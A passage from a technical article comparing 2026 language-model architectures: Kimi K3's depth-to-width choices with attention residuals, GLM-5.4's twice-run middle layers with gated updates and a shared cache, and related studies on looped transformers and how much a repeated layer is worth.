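|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 60 and 75 (tied) |
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 75 |

The shift towards depth appears only in the first row, which contains the best models of both kinds. In the other rows, the best ratio with attention residuals was either the same as with the ordinary stream or higher, and a higher ratio means fewer, wider layers. Differences near the optimum are also small. In the first row, the ordinary model with a ratio of 45 was 0.004 nats worse than the one with 60.

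Very deep and narrow models did badly with or without attention residuals. With the fewest heads, lowering the ratio from its best value to 15 raised the loss by 0.079 nats in the ordinary model and by 0.075 with attention residuals. The sweep is therefore weak evidence that models with attention residuals should have many more layers. Attention residuals did lower the loss in all 25 comparisons, by 0.019 to 0.063 nats, which is good evidence that they help at every shape.

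The Kimi Team does not treat the ratio of 45 as a recommendation, because deeper models take longer to generate each token. K3 has a ratio of 77. According to Moonshot AI, it has 96 attention heads, slightly more than one per layer. That number of heads per layer is outside the range of the sweep, but in the closest row the best ratio was 75. The similarity to K3's ratio may be a coincidence, since K3 has about 450 times as many active parameters as the models in the sweep.

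K3 has 32 more layers than Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot also changed the attention design and the expert layers, so comparing the two models cannot show whether attention residuals made the extra depth worthwhile. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, also has 93 layers. According to Raschka, its main change was a different attention method in 24 of them.

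## GLM-5.4: running the middle layers twice

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 deeper than its predecessor by adding layers, while Z.ai reused existing layers in GLM-5.4. The model has the same 78 layers as GLM-5, but it runs layers 27 to 54 twice, so each token goes through 106 layer applications. If every application takes the same amount of computation, GLM-5.4 does 36 percent more computation per token with the same number of stored weights, about 750 billion. In its announcement, quoted in OhmyNews' *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"*, Z.ai says that memory tasks benefit from more parameters and reasoning tasks from more effective computation.

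The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer (2018), which applied one shared block of layers repeatedly. Later models such as Huginn (2025) kept separate layers at both ends of the stack and repeated only the middle. GLM-5.4 has the same layout.

### What the second pass adds to the stream

The residual stream that leaves layer 54 and re-enters layer 27 still contains everything the first pass wrote. On the second pass, the same weights read a similar input, so they tend to write similar updates, which add up to a larger change than unrelated updates would.

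Suppose every layer writes an update of length 1, and updates from different layers are unrelated. The table shows the stream that layer 55 receives, excluding the embedding.

| What the loop does | Length of the stream | Share of squared length from layers 1–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs once | 7.3 | 48% |
| Runs twice, with unrelated updates | 9.1 | 32% |
| Runs twice, with identical updates | 11.7 | 19% |
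| Runs twice, with identical updates at half size | 7.3 | 48% |

In the third row, each of the 28 looped layers contributes an update of length 2, so the loop adds 28 × 4 = 112 to the stream's squared length instead of 28. Layer 55 normalises the stream before reading it, so the updates from layers 1 to 26 reach it at about 63 percent of their usual strength. GLM-5's upper layers learned to work with the mixture in the first row.

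Halving the updates solves the problem if the two passes write the same thing. If they write unrelated things, halving leaves the loop with less influence than a single ordinary pass. GLM-5.4 uses learned gates instead. According to Raschka, a separate gate for each pass controls how much of its update enters the stream, and DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari* adds that the amount varies by token. In simplified form, with u1 and u2 for the two passes' updates,

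stream after the loop = h + g1·u1 + g2·u2

With g1 = 1 and g2 = 0, this is an ordinary single pass. The gates therefore let training introduce the second pass gradually.

Z.ai has not yet released the weights, so outsiders cannot measure how similar the two passes are in GLM-5.4. *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, measured this in other looped models. In both passes, the layers used many of the same experts and attended to many of the same tokens. The second pass's updates were much larger than the first's and pointed in similar directions, so the second pass mostly amplified the first. These models multiply every update in the loop by one half to keep the residual stream from growing too large.

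In the second pass, attention heads also put less weight on the start of the text, where many of them otherwise put most of their weight, and more on relevant tokens. The researchers think this may help the model use examples in its prompt, but they have not shown that this shift causes the gain.

### One cache for two passes

In a standard looped model, each pass computes its own keys and values and stores them for every earlier token. GLM-5.4 stores about 93 KiB per token, according to Raschka's estimate. Separate caches for both passes would raise this to about 126 KiB, adding about 33 GiB for a million-token text.

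GLM-5.4 avoids most of this extra memory by reusing the first pass's keys and values for distant text in the second pass. The second pass stores its own only for the most recent 128 tokens, which takes about 4 MiB in total. It also reuses the first pass's sparse attention selection, in which a small component chooses which earlier tokens to read. The overlap between passes in the *SMELT* models suggests why this can work. However, the values changed more between passes than the queries and keys did, so reusing the cache probably loses some information the second pass would have read.

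Sharing a cache can also sharply lower a model's scores. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters to use a fixed number of passes, then made every pass read only the final pass's keys and values for earlier tokens. Its GSM8K score fell from 50.6 to 21.2. Sharing did much less harm in models whose states had nearly stopped changing by the last pass, because the final cache then differs little from what the later passes would have stored.

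GLM-5.4 shares the cache from the first pass rather than the last, and its states are unlikely to settle in only two passes. Its additional training probably taught it to work with the shared cache.

### Other looped models

The table compares GLM-5.4 with three other looped models from 2026. Loopie-20B, from *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), repeats each layer immediately instead of repeating a block of layers.

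| Model | Repeated part | Distinct layers | Layer applications | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 | 28 middle layers, twice | 78 | 106 | 93 KiB |
| NVIDIA's 4B model | 20 middle layers, twice | 36 | 56 | 224 KiB |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 12 middle layers, three times | 24 | 48 | 192 KiB |
| Loopie-20B | Each layer, twice | 27 | 54 | – |

NVIDIA's model and Inkling 2 Mini both store 4 KiB per layer application, so their caches grow with every pass. They also limit the stream differently from GLM-5.4. NVIDIA's model feeds in the output of its first eight layers again before each pass, which keeps the early information from fading. It also normalises the length of its updates. In Inkling 2 Mini, all three passes start from the output of layer 6, and the second and third also receive a gated message from the previous pass. This keeps the full updates of earlier passes from accumulating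 in the stream.

### Converting a trained model

Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by training the pretrained GLM-5 further with the loop in place. It found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones for the same compute, according to the Russian news report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026). The extra training matters because repeating a block in a finished model without further training usually makes the model worse, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*.

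Z.ai tested the conversion on a 30-billion-parameter model. The converted model took about 10 percent more training compute than the ordinary version. Its score on AIME 2025, a 30-question competition maths exam, rose from 19.17 to 30.42 percent, or about 3.4 more correct answers per attempt. Z.ai also saw clear gains on science problems and long texts in internal tests, according to Inc. Russia.

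The extra compute alone is unlikely to explain these gains. On the loss curve that the Kimi Team fitted for ordinary models, 10 percent more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5 percent. But the looped model also uses more compute for each token it generates, so the test does not show that it beats an ordinary model that uses as much compute per token.

Shorter answers offset part of the extra computation. OhmyNews reports 10 to 15 percent fewer output tokens, and Inc. Russia reports 10 to 14 percent fewer reasoning tokens on several benchmarks. With 36 percent more layer applications per token and 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens, GLM-5.4 would still do about 16 to 22 percent more work per answer. Z.ai interprets the shorter answers as reasoning that has moved from written text into the loop. It also acknowledges that the model sometimes reasons for too long, rechecking its conclusions.

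*Learning from Recurrence* (Chen, Elsdon and Goksen, 2026) tests the effect of additional passes more directly in a smaller experiment. It converts a 16-layer OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters so that its four middle layers can run repeatedly, then trains it and an ordinary copy on the same 50 billion additional tokens. The ordinary model scored 44.05 percent on GSM8K. The looped model scored 40.86 percent with one pass and 56.18 percent with four, which use 28 layer applications.

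The researchers then decoded the prediction after each pass. The most likely token stayed the same through all four passes at 95.6 percent of positions. Where it changed, the new token was already among the first pass's top five in 99.4 percent of cases. The extra passes mostly adjusted the ranking of plausible tokens, much as late layers do in ordinary models, and a few such changes can redirect a long solution. The passes could also be doing new intermediate computation that the decoded predictions don't show, because a pass can write information that only later tokens use.

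When the researchers trained the looped block to reproduce the model's own four-pass answers in a single pass, its one-pass score rose to 48.52 percent. Training can therefore build some of the benefit of extra passes into the weights.

Z.ai claims that the full GLM-5.4 has abilities comparable to those of models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. When it announced the model, it had not published full benchmark tables or the weights, and no independent results were available. The 30-billion-parameter experiment is good evidence that converting a model can help, but it is not enough to support Z.ai's claim about the full model.

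### How much a repeated layer is worth

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 dense models from scratch to measure the value of a repeated pass. Each model had 20 layer applications per token. The first two and last two layers ran once each, and the 16 applications between them came from 16 layers run once, 8 run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. Models of the same width therefore used nearly the same computation per token, but those with more repetition had fewer parameters.

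They fitted one formula to all the results:

effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_rec the number in repeated layers, and r the number of passes. A φ of 1 would mean that running a layer twice is as good as having two different layers, while a φ of 0 would mean that the extra passes add nothing. The best fit for φ was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

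| Passes | Parameters, compared with an ordinary model of the same width | Value of one repeated layer, in distinct layers | Additional loss at equal training compute (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 1.4 | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.9 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 31% | 2.6 | 0.09–0.12 |

For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four passes has about 200 million parameters that run once and 210 million that run four times. The formula gives it 200 + 1.89 × 210, or about 600 million effective parameters, while Schwethelm and colleagues give 580 million. Training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with a billion parameters. These results agree with Z.ai's finding about models trained from scratch.

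As a rough guide, the same formula would make GLM-5.4's 28 repeated layers worth about 38.5 distinct layers, so the whole model would count as 88.5 layers instead of 78. That is a 13 percent gain for 36 percent more computation per token, far from a threefold or fourfold increase in parameters. But the formula comes from small dense models and describes how well they predict ordinary text. The researchers found no consistent effect of looping on maths word problems in models of these sizes, so we can't use the formula to confirm or rule out a larger gain in reasoning.

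The value of φ also depends on the design. Using two parallel residual streams between passes raised it to 0.65, and some models with two passes then matched or beat the ordinary ones. The comparison somewhat favours looping, because the ordinary models did not get parallel streams. Computing gradients through only the last half of the passes lowered φ to 0.38, though it also reduced the loss because training took less compute. Huang and colleagues found that similar shortcuts help a model share its cache, so the same training method can make passes take less memory to store but also make them less useful.

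### Replacing the lost parameters with experts

At equal compute, a dense looped model must have fewer parameters than an ordinary one. A mixture-of-experts model can avoid this by adding experts, since each token still uses only a few of them.

The *SMELT* researchers matched the computation per token, total parameters and cache size of looped and ordinary models. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped one runs its middle six layers twice, for 18 layer applications. To pay for the additional applications, the researchers narrowed it to a width of 1,056, then raised the number of experts to 288 to restore the lost parameters. Computation grows roughly with layer applications times width squared, so the two models need almost the same amount:

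18 × 1,056² ≈ 1.02 × 12 × 1,280²

Across four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, the looped models reached the same loss with 6.8 to 18.0 percent less training compute. They also scored higher on nearly all the matched benchmark comparisons, and they improved more on code than on any other kind of training text. In the researchers' tests, looping the middle half of the layers worked better than looping the whole stack, and running the loop twice worked better than running it three or four times.

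This result does not contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, because looping reduced the number of parameters in their models but not in the *SMELT* models. It also shows that Z.ai's difficulty with training from scratch is not universal. However, the *SMELT* models needed a different width, number of experts and number of attention heads to benefit from looping. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) proposes a single formula for dense and expert models that reduces to the ordinary scaling law when the model runs only once.

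### Repeating each layer or the whole block

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of running a small stack of layers twice. Repeating each layer gives the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, while repeating the whole stack gives 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. In a model with 6 billion parameters, whole-stack repetition had the higher average score on eight benchmarks at first, but layer repetition overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. They suggest that a layer is easier to share between neighbouring steps than between distant ones, because its inputs may be very different at distant steps.

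The order also affects which computations are possible. If a fact is stored below the layer that needs it, the model can look it up on the second pass through a repeated block, but not when each layer is repeated in place, because both runs of the lower layer then come before the layer that needs the fact. The eight benchmarks do not include long chains of reasoning, so they might not show this advantage.

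Layer repetition is also easier to train across many chips than repeating the whole stack, which requires the last group of chips to send its output back to the first. *A Pipeline-Parallel System for Depth-Recurrent Models* (Xi, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheduler that treats each pass as a separate visit to the same chips. On models whose 32 or 48 layers all run twice, it lowered peak memory by up to 32.8 percent and, with the same compute budget, raised the best training speed by up to 12.7 percent. These gains reduce the practical advantage of layer repetition.

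Loopie-20B also beat an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model on the same eight benchmarks. It trailed at first and took the lead after about 600 billion of 800 billion training tokens. Gao and colleagues matched the two models on time per training step, not on number of operations. They estimate that Loopie-20B performs about 1.42 times as many operations, but storing fewer layers saves memory, which allows larger batches and makes better use of the chips. On this hardware, looping can therefore give better results for the same time per training step, even though it takes more arithmetic.

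### How many passes

Gao and colleagues also chose two passes, because the benefit of each further pass shrank relative to that of adding the same number of distinct layers. The repeated layers in NVIDIA's model and GLM-5.4 also run twice, while Huginn trained with 32 passes. If a model can stop early, allowing more passes need not increase the compute used on every question. Z.ai is studying ways to give hard tasks more passes than easy ones, according to Inc. Russia, and plans a much larger next model with more parameters and deeper computation.
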